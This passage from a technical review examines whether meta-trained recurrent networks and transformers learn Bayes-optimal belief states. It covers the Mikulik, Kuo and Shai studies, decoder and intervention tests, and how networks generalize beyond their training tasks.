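| Output dissimilarity, network to Bayes | 0.162 | 0.0006 | 0.114 | 0.002 |
| State dissimilarity, Bayes to network | 0.209 | 0.015 | 0.061 | 0.021 |
| Output dissimilarity, Bayes to network | 0.152 | 0.030 | 0.045 | 0.104 |

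The output dissimilarities for the coin seem to be averages per prediction, while the difference in behavior is a total for 20 predictions.

### Why the match is better in one direction

The trained coin network's state translates into a Bayesian belief with an error of only 0.031. A Bayesian predictor that starts from the translated belief gives nearly the same predictions as the network. Mikulik and colleagues found low output dissimilarity in this direction for almost every task, which means the Bayesian agent simulates the network well.

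In the other direction, the translated states again look accurate, with an error of 0.015, but the network's predictions from them are noticeably off. The output dissimilarity is 0.030, which is about the penalty for predicting 0.62 when the right answer is 0.5, and roughly a hundred times the network's deviation from the Bayesian predictor when it runs undisturbed. In one of the Gaussian prediction tasks, the output dissimilarity was 0.746.

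The team attributes this to the networks keeping sufficient statistics that are not minimal, as in the example with states *a* and *b*. A translator that must map Beta(3,2) to a single hidden state will then produce something between *a* and *b*. The network may never enter that state on its own, so training would not have shaped its output there.

This explanation is plausible, but the figures also fit another one. In the trained coin network, the belief accounts for about 98% of the variation in the two leading components, so those components can record little about the order of the flips. The other 62 components contain 6% of the variance, and the procedure replaces them all with averages. They could record the order, and they could also record other functions of the two counts. The belief would completely determine those functions, but the procedure would still erase them, so the network's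 predictions would go wrong even if its statistics were minimal.

To try to separate the two explanations, researchers could average out the same 62 components in the network's own states and check whether the predictions go wrong in the same way. Mikulik and colleagues do not report such a control.

A reviewer of the paper by Mikulik and colleagues suggested that the extra information in the network might instead reflect accidental patterns in the training data. If so, the trained and Bayes-optimal agents might behave differently on tasks unlike those in training, and the reviewer wanted the team to test this.

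### What untrained networks reveal about the test

The team also ran its analysis on untrained networks with random weights. These scored nearly the same as trained networks on several of the structural measures, so a high score on those measures means little.

The share of variance in the leading components does not distinguish trained networks from untrained ones. It was higher before training than after in 10 of the 14 tasks. That two to four components describe most of a network's activity is therefore not evidence that the network has learned to track a belief.

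State dissimilarity works better as a measure in the prediction tasks. In the coin task, the error in mapping the network's state to the Bayes-optimal agent's state fell from 0.343 to 0.031 with training, and it also fell severalfold in most of the other tasks. Training evidently reorganized the leading components so that they follow the counts.

In the bandits, state dissimilarity was already low before training. With uniform priors it fell only from 0.036 to 0.023, and in the other bandit with rewards of 0 or 1 it rose from 0.028 to 0.040. Mikulik and colleagues attribute the low starting values to a *reservoir effect*. A large network with random weights is likely to end up in a different state after every different history, so its state records everything that has happened without summarizing it. The translator can learn to compute counts from this record even though the network hasn't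 computed them.

One reviewer of Mikulik and colleagues also worried that the structural results might be partly due to the flexibility of the translator, which has three hidden layers. No translator can recover information that the hidden state has lost, so a good translation shows that the information is there, but not that the network has computed the belief in a form it can use.

In the bandits, the output dissimilarity from network to Bayes falls sharply with training, from 0.114 to 0.002 with uniform priors. Most of that drop seems to reflect a change in behavior. Before training, the output dissimilarities in the four bandits were 0.114, 0.150, 0.419 and 0.085, while the differences in behavior were 0.109, 0.151, 0.415 and 0.083. We would expect such similar figures if a Bayesian agent using beliefs translated from an untrained network played about as well as the real Bayesian agent.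 The untrained network would then already contain the information and only lack a good rule for acting on it.

Translating from the Bayes-optimal agent to the network gives the weakest result. In three of the four bandits, the output dissimilarity was higher after training than before. In the fourth, the Gaussian-reward bandit, it fell only from 0.438 to 0.430. When the team placed a translated Bayesian belief in the trained network for that task, the network's choices were about as far from optimal as those of an untrained network. The leading components had translated almost perfectly, with an error of 0.018, so the choice of lever must depend heavily on components that the procedure averages out.

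The structural evidence is thus much stronger for prediction than for action. In the prediction tasks, training makes the network's main components resemble a belief state. In the bandit tasks, the trained networks hold enough information to recover the belief, but the untrained ones apparently do too.

The results may also depend on the choice of inputs. The trained network generated the bandit histories for all the comparisons, including those with untrained networks. A good player soon concentrates on one lever, so the test covers mainly the histories that good play produces. A reviewer of Mikulik and colleagues' paper asked whether the results would differ if the optimal agent chose the levers instead.

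### Shorter memory and longer episodes

At one reviewer's suggestion, the team added agents with limited memory. These networks had no hidden state and saw only a fixed number of recent steps. When that number was small, performance dropped sharply. In some tasks, such as those with three possible outcomes, a window as long as the episode restored nearly all of the lost performance, but in others performance leveled off below the LSTM's.

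These agents' results confirm that the tasks require memory and that the behavioral measures can detect a poor agent. They don't resolve the concern about the translator, because Mikulik and colleagues report only the limited agents' performance, not how well their internal states translate into beliefs.

The team also ran its networks for 30 steps, 10 more than in training. In the examples it shows, the predictions kept following the Bayesian ones, and the bandit player's regret stayed close to the benchmark's. After 25 flips, the total number of heads and tails is higher than any in training, so a network that had only memorized an answer for each familiar pair of counts would have had trouble. This suggests that the networks learned an update rule that works somewhat beyond the training range. However, this is a mild test of generalization because the extra steps still come from the same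 kinds of coins and levers.

The conference's reviewers also questioned how far the findings extend to harder problems. In the abstract on the conference website, Mikulik and colleagues write that memory-based meta-learning "is a general technique" for approximating Bayes-optimal agents, including on tasks that nobody can solve exactly. One reviewer objected that success on a two-armed bandit after 100 million training steps is no evidence for this. Another version of the paper says more cautiously that the method "might serve as a general technique". All four reviewers favored acceptance, and the paper was a conference spotlight. But the meta-review, which sums up the case for acceptance, calls analytically solvable tasks "fundamentally different from problems of real significance".

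The difficulty is hard to avoid because the method compares the network with a known optimum. The team notes that researchers could also use simulation to compare two trained agents with each other. This would not require a known optimum, but they would still need test histories that cover enough of what the agents might encounter.

### What happens within a step

Even a perfect match in both directions would not show how the network computes its choice from its state. The two conditions for simulation apply only to the outputs and the states between steps, not to the calculations that produce them.

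One player might look up the best lever in a finished table, while another searches through every continuation of the game before each pull. If they make the same choices and keep only the counts between pulls, they would therefore simulate each other perfectly.

Mikulik and colleagues define the benchmark's optimal choice by a recursion that compares all the possible consequences of pulling each lever, but they run the benchmark from a table of indices calculated in advance. They could have used the recursion instead, and if the indices were exact, a simulation test would have given the same results.

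The reviewer who questioned the claims about harder tasks also pointed out that in chess and Go, knowing everything relevant about the position does not make the best move easy to find, which is why programs look ahead. The reviewer thought the LSTM agents, as the team had set them up, could not do this. But in a two-armed bandit, the optimal values vary smoothly with the counts, so a network can learn a good direct mapping from counts to choices. The experiment therefore shows that networks can behave near-optimally on problems that require little search. It does not test what they would do on problems where looking ahead helps.

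A search that extended over several steps would be easier to detect, because the network would have to store intermediate results in its hidden state alongside the counts. The Bayesian agent's state maps poorly onto the network's, so the network could be storing such results, but a record of the order of events could cause the same mismatch. Whatever the trained coin networks store besides the belief has almost no effect on their predictions, since a Bayesian predictor given only the belief translated from their hidden state makes nearly the same predictions.

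## Where do hidden states differ from Bayesian beliefs?

The bandit agents trained by Mikulik and colleagues played almost optimally, but they usually chose badly when the team replaced their hidden state with one translated from a Bayesian belief. One possible reason is that such networks store more than the belief. Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, repeated the comparison on a wider range of tasks, including some in which the hidden facts change during an episode. They also compared RL² with an agent of the same design that builds its memory by learning to predict what will happen next. RL² usually earned a near-optimal return, but its internal states differed considerably from the minimal belief state, while those of the predicting agent were closer to it.

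### One design, two training signals

In both agents, a recurrent layer of 256 units takes the current observation, the last action and the reward as input. It feeds a *bottleneck* layer of 4 to 16 units, and a small policy network chooses the action from the bottleneck alone. The network recomputes the bottleneck at each step, so only the recurrent layer carries information from one step to the next.

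RL² learns everything from reward. In the predictive agent, reward trains only the policy network. The recurrent layer and the bottleneck form the encoder of a variational autoencoder, a kind of network that compresses its input into a probability distribution over a few hidden variables. Two further networks take a sample m from this distribution, together with the agent's action a, and predict the next observation o and the next reward r. The encoder learns to maximize

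log p(oₜ₊₁ | mₜ, aₜ) + log p(rₜ₊₁ | mₜ, aₜ) − β KL(qₜ ‖ qₜ₋₁)

where qₜ is the distribution in the bottleneck at step t and β is a small weight, here 0.01. The first two terms favor accurate predictions. The last one discourages changes to the distribution that do not improve them.

A network trained on reward learns to distinguish two histories only as far as the difference affects its choices or its estimate of future reward. If it is trained to predict observations, it learns to distinguish any histories that make different observations likely, and the best predictions come from the Bayesian posterior. We therefore expect an agent trained on prediction to have more belief-like hidden states, even though it is never given the true belief during training.

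### The tasks

Kuo and colleagues chose tasks simple enough for them to compute the belief and the optimal policy:

- The stationary bandit is the familiar machine with two independent levers, played for 40 pulls.
- In the changing bandit, each lever is in a good or a bad state, for example paying with probability 0.9 or 0.1, and switches with probability 0.1 at every step. The belief is one probability per lever. If a lever starts at 0.5 and pays out, the probability that it is good rises to 0.9, then slips to 0.82 before the next pull because the lever may have switched.
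- In the Tiger task, one door hides a treasure worth 10 and the other a tiger that costs 100. For a cost of 1, the agent can listen, which reveals the tiger's side correctly with probability 0.8 or, in the harder version, 0.7. In the moving version, the tiger also changes doors with probability 0.1 at every step.
- The oracle bandit has eleven levers and lasts six pulls. One of the first ten levers pays 5 and the other nine pay 1. The eleventh pays a tenth of the good lever's number, so a payout of 0.3 means that lever 3 is the good one.
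- In the hidden-goal task, the agent drives a cart along a track towards a goal at +1 or −1, and it can only infer which from noisy rewards that depend on its distance from the goal.

The Tiger task shows what a minimal state would look like. Suppose the tiger stays put and listening is 80% accurate. After one growl from the left, the belief that the tiger is on the left is 0.8, and opening the right door would earn 10 × 0.8 − 100 × 0.2 = −12 on average. A second growl from the left raises the belief to 0.94 and the expected payoff to 3.5, and a third raises them to 0.98 and 8.3. Hearing left, right, left also gives a belief of 0.8, so an agent with a minimal state would be in the same state as after a single growl from the left.

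### High returns from redundant states

Kuo and colleagues used the four measures from the 2020 study. They translated states from network to belief and from belief to network, and in each direction measured the state error and the translation's effect on the output. For the output, they always compared returns. The Bayes-optimal agent generated their test episodes, whereas Mikulik's team had used the trained network's own play. The table gives the average state errors for the bottleneck layer, with the symmetric version of the changing bandit and a listening accuracy of 0.8 for both Tiger tasks.

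| Task | RL² near-optimal? | Network to belief, RL² | Network to belief, predictive | Belief to network, RL² | Belief to network, predictive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary bandit | yes | 0.054 | 0.018 | 0.054 | 0.008 |
| Changing bandit | yes | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.024 | 0.011 |
| Tiger, fixed | yes | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.080 | 0.029 |
| Tiger, moving | yes | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.063 | 0.018 |
| Oracle bandit | no | 0.065 | 0.001 | 0.513 | 0.023 |
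| Hidden-goal cart | yes | 0.024 | 0.002 | 0.305 | 0.132 |

On the changing bandit and both Tiger tasks, the belief can be recovered from RL²'s bottleneck about as well as from the predictive agent's, so RL² does keep track of the belief there. But when the bottleneck state is predicted from the belief, the errors are two to four times as high for RL² as for the predictive agent. We would expect this if RL² often represents one belief by several different states. Part of the gap may instead reflect the scale of the activations, because a layer whose activations vary more will tend to produce larger squared errors, and Kuo and colleagues don't mention rescaling them when they describe the procedure.

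The stationary bandit shows a different mismatch. The belief can be recovered from RL²'s bottleneck with an error of 0.054, and from its recurrent layer with an error of 0.012. The bottleneck seems to lose part of the belief that the recurrent layer keeps. This doesn't necessarily hurt the agent, because the policy network only needs enough information for the present choice. The recurrent layer also has to keep whatever later choices may depend on.

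Also, the predictive agent's representation is compact only in its bottleneck. In the recurrent layers of both agents, the errors in mapping beliefs to network states remained large, and on the stationary bandit the error was larger for the predictive agent (0.214) than for RL² (0.114). The predictive agent thus still carries more than the belief from step to step. It keeps a redundant record of the episode and extracts a compact belief from that record each time it acts.

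### Where the return falls short too

On the hardest Tiger setting, with a moving tiger and a listening accuracy of 0.7, only the predictive agent approached the optimal return. Old growls become less informative because the tiger may have moved since. Even an endless run of growls from one side would raise the belief that the tiger is there to only about 0.92, barely above the 0.91 needed for opening the other door to have a positive expected reward. An agent that is slightly overconfident about the tiger's position can therefore lose a lot of reward.

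RL² also failed on the oracle bandit. The best policy is to pull the oracle lever once and then the good lever five times, which earns 25.55 on average before discounting. Trying the ten ordinary levers in turn until finding the good one earns 14.4. RL² learned to pull the oracle lever first, giving up some immediate reward for the information, but did not consistently pull the lever the oracle identified.

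The state measures suggest that RL²'s recurrent layer contains the oracle's answer in most runs, but that much of it is lost before the bottleneck, the layer from which the policy network chooses actions. The belief about the good lever can be translated from the recurrent layer with an average error of 0.005, and from the bottleneck with an average error of 0.065. Both errors vary widely between training runs, so this is only a likely explanation.

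Kuo and colleagues attribute the failure to inadequate representation learning, but their predictive agent also gets more feedback. Whenever it pulls a lever after consulting the oracle, the error in its payout prediction directly trains the link between the oracle's number and that lever, even if the pull earned little. RL² has to learn the same link from its effect on the return. The predictive agent's better policy might therefore come from this denser feedback as well as from its more compact state.

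### Does a more belief-like state help on a new task?

To test transfer, Kuo and colleagues trained both agents on the moving Tiger with a listening accuracy of 0.7, then ran them at 0.8 without further training. The predictive agent's average return was −15.9, close to the optimum, while RL²'s was −25.6. They take this as a sign that a better representation improves generalization.

The result is hard to interpret that way. RL² was already below the optimum on the setting it had trained on, so it may have carried a poor policy over to the new setting instead of failing to generalize a good one. The predictive agent could also have reached its score without making much use of a belief. Episodes in this task last 30 to 40 steps. If the reported returns use the paper's discount factor of 0.95, an agent that always listened and never opened a door would score −15.7 over 30 steps or −17.4 over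 40.

In a second transfer test, the good lever in the oracle bandit was always among levers 1 to 5 at first, then always among levers 6 to 10. The predictive agent adapted faster than RL². Both agents kept training after the switch, so the test measures how quickly they learn new weights, not how well they adapt with frozen weights.

When the team removed the KL term from the predictive agent, the error from network to belief rose from 0.001 to 0.244 on the oracle bandit. It rose less on most other tasks and fell slightly on the changing bandit. Letting reward train the encoder as well improved the match a little on the stationary bandit but not in general. The narrow layer cannot explain the difference between the agents, since RL² has one too. The difference seems to come mainly from prediction, with the KL term needed on some tasks to keep the representation compact.

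### Agents built to carry a belief

The predictive agent belongs to a family of methods designed with a component for an approximate belief. The best-known is VariBAD (variational Bayes-adaptive deep reinforcement learning), by Luisa Zintgraf and colleagues. It estimates which task the agent is in using variational inference, which fits a simple distribution to a posterior that is too hard to calculate. The policy then acts on the current state and this estimate, much as the theory of Bayes-adaptive decision processes prescribes. Kuo and colleagues modeled their agent on VariBAD but dropped its assumption that the hidden task stays the same throughout.

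*Learning Task Belief Similarity with Latent Dynamics for Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang and Qian, 2025) points out that many meta-reinforcement learning methods learn their belief about the task by reconstructing rewards, so they have little to learn from when rewards are rare. The paper's agent, SimBelief, therefore combines a belief about the specific task with one about how that task resembles others. It learns the resemblance by comparing the tasks' rewards, their transitions and the actions that lead from one state to the next.

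With these agents, researchers know where to look for the belief, whereas in RL² they have to search for it. But designed beliefs need the same tests as learned ones, because they may also be inaccurate. VariBAD's belief is an approximation by design, and in the predictive agent without its KL term, the layer intended for the belief held a poor version of it on the oracle bandit.

### What a trained decoder can show

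Many studies look for a belief by training a *decoder*, a separate model that estimates the belief from a network's activations. If the decoder succeeds on new episodes, the activations contain enough information to estimate the belief. But the decoder may have calculated the belief itself from activations that only record events, as it could with the untrained bandit networks in the 2020 study.

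*Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning* (Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues, 2023) compared recurrent networks before and after training them to predict reward in tasks that neuroscientists had used with mice. In one task, an odor is followed by a drink 1.2 to 2.8 seconds later, except on 10% of trials, when no drink comes. As time passes without a drink, a Bayesian observer becomes more confident that none is coming. The networks chose no actions, and their training target was a single number, the expected future reward.

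For this task, a linear decoder explained 67% of the variance of the beliefs in the trained networks, but it also explained 41% in the same networks before training. Even networks that kept their random starting recurrent weights supported good estimates of both the reward and the belief when the scale of those weights was well chosen, although only the decoder and the final readout were trained.

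Hennig and colleagues found a clearer difference in how the activations changed over time. After an odor, the belief should return to its resting state once the last possible moment for a drink has passed, and the trained networks' activity largely did so. The effect of an odor also outlasted that of a drink in every trained network, as it should for a Bayesian observer, but not in the untrained ones. Networks with only two units could predict reward accurately even though their states were much less belief-like than those of larger networks, so good performance did not require a full belief.

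In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) trained several kinds of recurrent network to choose actions using Q-learning, a method that estimates the future reward from each action. They measured the mutual information between hidden state and belief, meaning how many bits one gives about the other. In a T-shaped maze, the agent sees at the start whether the treasure lies up or down and has to remember this along a corridor of 50 steps. The belief in this maze contains at most 6.67 bits, and the best networks reached about 6.5. No network with less than 5 bits of mutual information achieved the maximum return.

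The team then added hidden variables that had no bearing on the reward. During training, the hidden state lost information about these variables and gained information about the useful ones. This is evidence that reinforcement learning favors the relevant part of a belief, though it does not completely discard the rest. With four irrelevant variables, which had a lot of random variation, the hidden state still contained more information about them than about the maze. Mutual information also does not measure the format of the hidden state, since scrambling the hidden state in any reversible way would leave the mutual information unchanged.

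In *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?* (2021), Alver and Precup test the Bayesian reading from behavior alone. They compare RL² with an agent whose memory they erase after every episode, but which they tell the identity of the task from the second episode on. In a bandit where one lever always pays and the other never does, both agents guess on the first pull and then choose correctly, for an average of 9.5 payouts in 10 pulls. In a corridor with a goal at one end, both search for the goal once and then go straight to it. Alver and Precup conclude that RL²'s memory acts as a belief about the task. The experiment shows that the memory helps the agent as much as being told the task. With only two possible tasks, though, remembering one fact is enough, and an agent that had stored "left paid" would behave exactly like one with a probability distribution over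 the two tasks.

Researchers can test whether a network uses a decoded belief by changing that belief inside the network and observing what the agent does. For example, an agent in the Tiger task might have heard one growl from the left and be about to listen again. Researchers could overwrite the part of its state that seems to encode the belief with the values from an episode in which it heard three growls from the right. If the policy depends on that part, the agent should now open the left door. If it keeps listening, the decoded information was present but did not drive the choice.

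### Belief geometry in transformers

The most detailed evidence on both decoding and intervention comes from networks that only predict. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on sequences from small hidden Markov models. Such a model moves at random between a few hidden states and emits a symbol at each move. The transformer sees only the symbols. As more of them arrive, an ideal observer updates a probability distribution over the hidden states:

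η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

Here η is the old belief as a row of probabilities, x is the new symbol, and T⁽ˣ⁾ is the table of probabilities for emitting x while moving from one hidden state to another. Multiplying by **1**, a column of ones, adds up the entries, so dividing by that sum makes the new probabilities sum to 1.

With three hidden states, every belief is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one state. For one of the processes, the points that the observer can reach form a fractal. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from the transformer's *residual stream*, the 64 numbers that its layers pass on at each position, to the true beliefs. The mapped activations reproduced the fractal, even when the team fitted the map on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. The pattern emerged gradually over training. When the team shuffled the beliefs among the inputs,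 all the points landed at the center of the triangle, so the fractal was not just a product of the fitting.

A second process has 36 distinct beliefs, some of which give the same probabilities for the next symbol but different probabilities for later ones. Distances between the transformer's internal representations closely followed distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95) but only weakly followed distances between next-symbol predictions (R² = 0.31), so the transformer had kept differences that matter only for later symbols. For this process, the map worked only on the activations of all layers together.

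Success with a linear decoder is more informative than success with a flexible one, because a linear map can do little calculation of its own. A linear representation of the beliefs is not necessary to solve the problem, since Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-set weights that predicts the second process perfectly without one. They say that they did not directly test whether their networks use the representation to carry out Bayesian updates.

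*Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) reports the same geometry in recurrent networks, LSTMs and transformers, across many training settings. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) describes an algorithm by which attention, the mechanism that combines information from earlier positions, can update beliefs within the limits of the transformer's architecture. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) reports that when the data come from several independent processes, transformers represent the belief about each one separately.

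Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, added the missing intervention. They trained transformers on the joint output of two small random processes, each of which receives the other's output as its input. They call these processes agents, but the trained network only predicts them and takes no actions. A linear map recovered the beliefs about both processes from the network's activations, with R² of at least 0.992. The team then overwrote the belief about one process with the belief from a different sequence and left the other alone. The network's predictions moved about 98% of the way from their original values to those Bayes' rule gives for the new combination of beliefs. Mixing the old and new beliefs gave predictions in between. These networks clearly use the belief to make predictions, although Ehrlich and colleagues could not steer every process they tried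 in this way.

One of Kuo and colleagues' measures intervenes on an acting agent in a limited way, by replacing the network's state with one calculated from the belief alone. In the changing bandit where one lever has more extreme odds than the other, RL²'s recurrent states matched the belief poorly, with an error of 0.105 against 0.049 for the predictive agent. Yet when acting on the replacement states, RL² came within 0.010 of the optimal return, and the predictive agent within 0.014. RL² therefore needed little or nothing beyond the belief to perform well on this task. However, the inserted belief always matched the agent's actual observations, so this result does not show how RL² would act on a false one.

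## What does the agent do on tasks outside its training distribution?

A Bayes-optimal policy is optimal only for its prior, which here is the distribution of training tasks. On other tasks, a meta-trained agent can fail for two reasons. The prior may fit the new task poorly, in which case even a perfect Bayesian agent would do badly. Or the network may stop behaving like a Bayesian agent, because training never corrected it on such tasks.

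### A coin that nearly always lands heads

Suppose a coin lands heads in 18 of 20 flips. An ideal agent trained on coins with uniformly distributed biases then has the belief Beta(19,3) and gives heads a probability of 19/22, or 0.86. A second ideal agent, trained on coins that mostly land tails, with biases drawn from Beta(1,5), starts each episode as if it had already seen four more tails than the first agent. Its belief is therefore Beta(19,7), and it gives heads a probability of 19/26, or 0.73.

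Neither agent is making a mistake. In Beta(1,5) episodes that open with 18 heads in 20 flips, the next flip is heads 73% of the time. The Beta(1,5) agent's prediction of 0.73 is too low only if the coin was drawn from a different distribution, and more flips would correct it. After 180 heads in 200 flips, that agent would predict 0.88 and the other 0.90.

More data does not always help an agent on a task outside its training distribution. Suppose an ideal agent trained only on coins whose probability of heads was 0.2 or 0.5, in equal numbers, and is now given a coin with a probability of 0.9. Each head multiplies the odds of 0.2 against 0.5 by 0.4, and each tail multiplies them by 1.6. After 18 heads and 2 tails, the odds are 0.4¹⁸ × 1.6², or about 1 in 5.7 million. The agent therefore predicts heads with a probability of about 0.5, and it will never go higher, however many heads it sees.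 Its prior probability for 0.9 was zero, and Bayes' rule multiplies the prior, so the posterior stays at zero.

If the coin's true bias is 0.9, this agent loses 1 bit per flip indefinitely, while a predictor that knew the bias would lose 0.47. The error doesn't show in the agent's belief, because the agent is as certain of 0.5 as it would be after a long run of flips from a fair coin. In general, the agent settles on whichever bias from training fits better, which is 0.2 if the true bias is below about 0.34 and 0.5 if it is above.

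### Why a real network may do neither

These calculations describe ideal agents. Training barely constrains what a real network does after such a history, because the history is so rare that a bad prediction after it hardly raises the average loss. Exactly 18 heads in the first 20 flips occurs in about one episode in 3,500 with Beta(1,5) coins, and in about one in 11,000 with the two coins.

For example, the prediction of a network trained on the two coins might follow a smooth curve as the share of heads changes. Training would determine the curve for the histories that are common during it. For other histories, the curve might level off at 0.5, as it does for the ideal agent, or continue up to 0.9, which would make the network better than the ideal agent on this coin. The network's predictions there might also be useless. The outcome depends on the architecture, the starting weights and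 the training algorithm.

An agent's predictions can get worse even on familiar tasks if the tasks last longer than they did in training. In *Bayesian Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Laplace Variational Recurrent Networks*, de Vries, He and colleagues (2025) trained recurrent networks to predict points on random curves from up to 50 examples. The prediction error fell at first but rose slightly once the networks received more than 50. An ideal Bayesian's expected error cannot rise with more data if the curves are drawn from its prior.

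### Do frozen agents keep improving with more data?

A learning method is *consistent* if, given unlimited data, it finds the right solution to any task. The ideal Beta(1,5) agent is consistent for coins, but the agent whose prior covers only two coins is not. *On the Practical Consistency of Meta-Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Xiong, Zintgraf and colleagues, 2021) classifies both RL² and VariBAD as inconsistent. Nothing guarantees that a frozen network can encode an unfamiliar task in its hidden state, or that it would respond sensibly if it did.

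To see whether this matters in practice, the team trained agents on one set of tasks and tested them on another. In the navigation task, the agent starts at the center of a circle and has to find a goal on the edge. It might train with goals on the left and then face goals at the top. In other tasks it controls a simulated cheetah or ant. The team scored each agent by

score = (return after adapting − return of an untrained network) / (return after training from scratch on the test task − return of an untrained network)

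An agent scores 1 if it adapts as well as one trained from scratch and 0 if it does no better than an untrained network. The team also tested versions of RL² and VariBAD whose weights kept changing on the new task, and MAML, which meta-trains good starting weights for further gradient descent.

| Agent | Navigation | Navigation, rare rewards | Cheetah, new speeds | Cheetah, speed to direction | Between cheetah and ant |
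|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL², frozen | −0.49 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| RL², weights updated | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| VariBAD, frozen | −0.20 | 0.03 | −0.05 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| VariBAD, weights updated | 0.91 | 0.29 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.66 |
| MAML | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

The frozen agents hardly adapted, and in the ordinary navigation task they did worse than untrained networks. However, they had only a few episodes to adapt, far fewer than the agents whose weights changed. The experiment therefore shows that frozen agents perform poorly on new tasks at first, but not whether they would keep improving over thousands of episodes.

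We also can't tell from the low scores whether the networks departed from Bayesian behavior. In the ordinary navigation task, the reward is the exact negative distance to the goal. If an agent's prior contains only goals on the left, a few rewards from a goal elsewhere would rule out every goal it considers possible. Bayes' rule would then require dividing by zero, so Bayesian theory makes no prediction that the network could violate.

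de Vries and colleagues looked for inconsistency in the hidden state itself. An ordinary recurrent network's hidden state is a single point, with no margin of error. The team used the *Laplace approximation* to put a Gaussian around this point, with a width calculated from how strongly the network's update responds to small changes in the hidden state. As an agent gathers evidence, the Gaussian should get narrower and also stop moving. In networks trained on a five-armed bandit and a small grid world, it kept getting narrower, but the divergence between one step's Gaussian and the next grew. The team concludes that the agents become more and more confident without settling on an answer.

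This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The test tasks came from the training distribution, so the result isn't direct evidence about unfamiliar ones. Only one version of the approximation showed the pattern, while the others stayed roughly constant. That version's formula adds to the Gaussian's precision at each step, so some of the narrowing seems built in. A hidden state may also keep changing for harmless reasons, such as counting the steps. The team compared the Gaussians with the general pattern expected of a posterior, whereas Mikulik's team compared its agents with the exact posterior and found close agreement in behavior.

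### When a network generalizes beyond its training tasks

The agent that knew only two coins is an extreme case of training on too few tasks. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) varied the number of tasks systematically. They trained transformers to predict y, a weighted sum of eight numbers x plus noise, from the x values. Each task has its own eight weights, which the transformer has to work out from up to 16 examples. They drew M tasks from a Gaussian distribution before training and then used only those M, with fresh inputs and noise each time.

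They compared the transformer with two ideal predictors. One knows the list of training tasks and averages their weights wᵢ according to how well each task fits the examples:

ŵ = Σᵢ wᵢ exp(−Eᵢ/2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−Eⱼ/2σ²)

Here Eᵢ is the total squared error of task i on the examples so far, and σ² is the variance of the noise. This predictor has the lowest possible training loss. The other predictor is *ridge regression*, which is Bayes-optimal when the weights are drawn from the Gaussian distribution.

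With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer matched an ideal Bayesian predictor whose prior is the list of training tasks. It did very well on those tasks and badly on new ones. With more tasks, its predictions moved towards ridge regression. Below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, further training on the same tasks made the transformer more specialized to them. Above the threshold, further training brought it closer to ridge regression, even though ridge regression has a higher loss on the training tasks. The transformer could then solve new tasks almost optimally, which the ideal Bayesian predictor could not do with the same list.

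A blurred memory of the thousands of training tasks does not seem to explain the transformer's performance on new tasks. The transformer outperformed a version of the ideal predictor that replaced each task in its list with a small Gaussian cloud, even when the cloud's width was chosen to work best on new tasks. The threshold also depended on the network and its training. A penalty on large weights lowered it, and extra capacity raised it in small models.

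This generalization was limited to new tasks from the same Gaussian distribution as the training tasks, so the transformer had learned the distribution behind its sample. By analogy, a network trained on a large enough collection of Beta(1,5) coins should predict 19/26, rather than 19/22, for an unfamiliar coin after 18 heads in 20 flips. In the bandit experiments by Wang's and Mikulik's teams, every episode had newly drawn odds, so there was no short list to memorize.

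### Why the switch happens

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) uses a trade-off between loss and complexity to explain why a network trained to lower its loss would settle on a rule with higher loss. For coins, the general rule is one short formula, (heads + 1)/(flips + 2), however many coins the training set contains. The specialized rule needs a list of every coin's bias, so it gets longer with each added coin.

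The team treats training itself as a kind of Bayesian inference, in which simpler rules start out with a higher probability and the data gradually favor the more accurate one. After N training steps on D tasks, the log odds in favor of the specialized rule are

η = γN¹⁻ᵅ ΔL(D) − ΔK(D)ᵝ

where ΔL is its advantage in loss and the last term is the penalty for its extra complexity. The team estimated complexity by compressing the code and data that each rule needs. It then fitted α, β and γ to the networks' predictions. With just these three numbers, the model reproduced the predictions of transformers on regression tasks with an average R² of 0.97, and it did similarly well on drawing balls from urns and on a classification task.

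Early in training, the complexity penalty dominates and the network follows the general rule. With enough training, the specialized rule's lower loss outweighs the penalty and the network specializes. This takes disproportionately longer with more tasks, so the threshold in the 2023 experiments might only reflect when the researchers stopped training. Wurgaft and colleagues did see a slow drift towards the specialized rule at high task diversity, contrary to what Raventós and colleagues had claimed in 2023. But they saw it in an urn task, whereas Raventós and colleagues studied regression and found the same threshold in small models after training four times as long.

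*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (Cagnetta and Christensen, 2026) derives the timing for the urn problem without fitting any parameters. Each document consists of symbols drawn from one of D fixed distributions over K symbols. With two symbols, each distribution is a coin, and the general rule gives exactly the 19/22 from the earlier example. The amount of data needed to learn this rule does not depend on D. To specialize, the network must estimate about DK numbers, and with N documents of T symbols each, even the best possible learner has an excess loss of about DK/(2NT). When D is large, the network therefore learns the general rule first and loses it later.

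They confirmed this pattern in small transformers. With 64 symbols and 32 distributions, the transformer specialized, and on new distributions it did worse than a uniform guess. With 8,192 distributions, it followed the general rule on both old and new ones. They argue that, given unlimited data and training, any sufficiently expressive network must eventually specialize.

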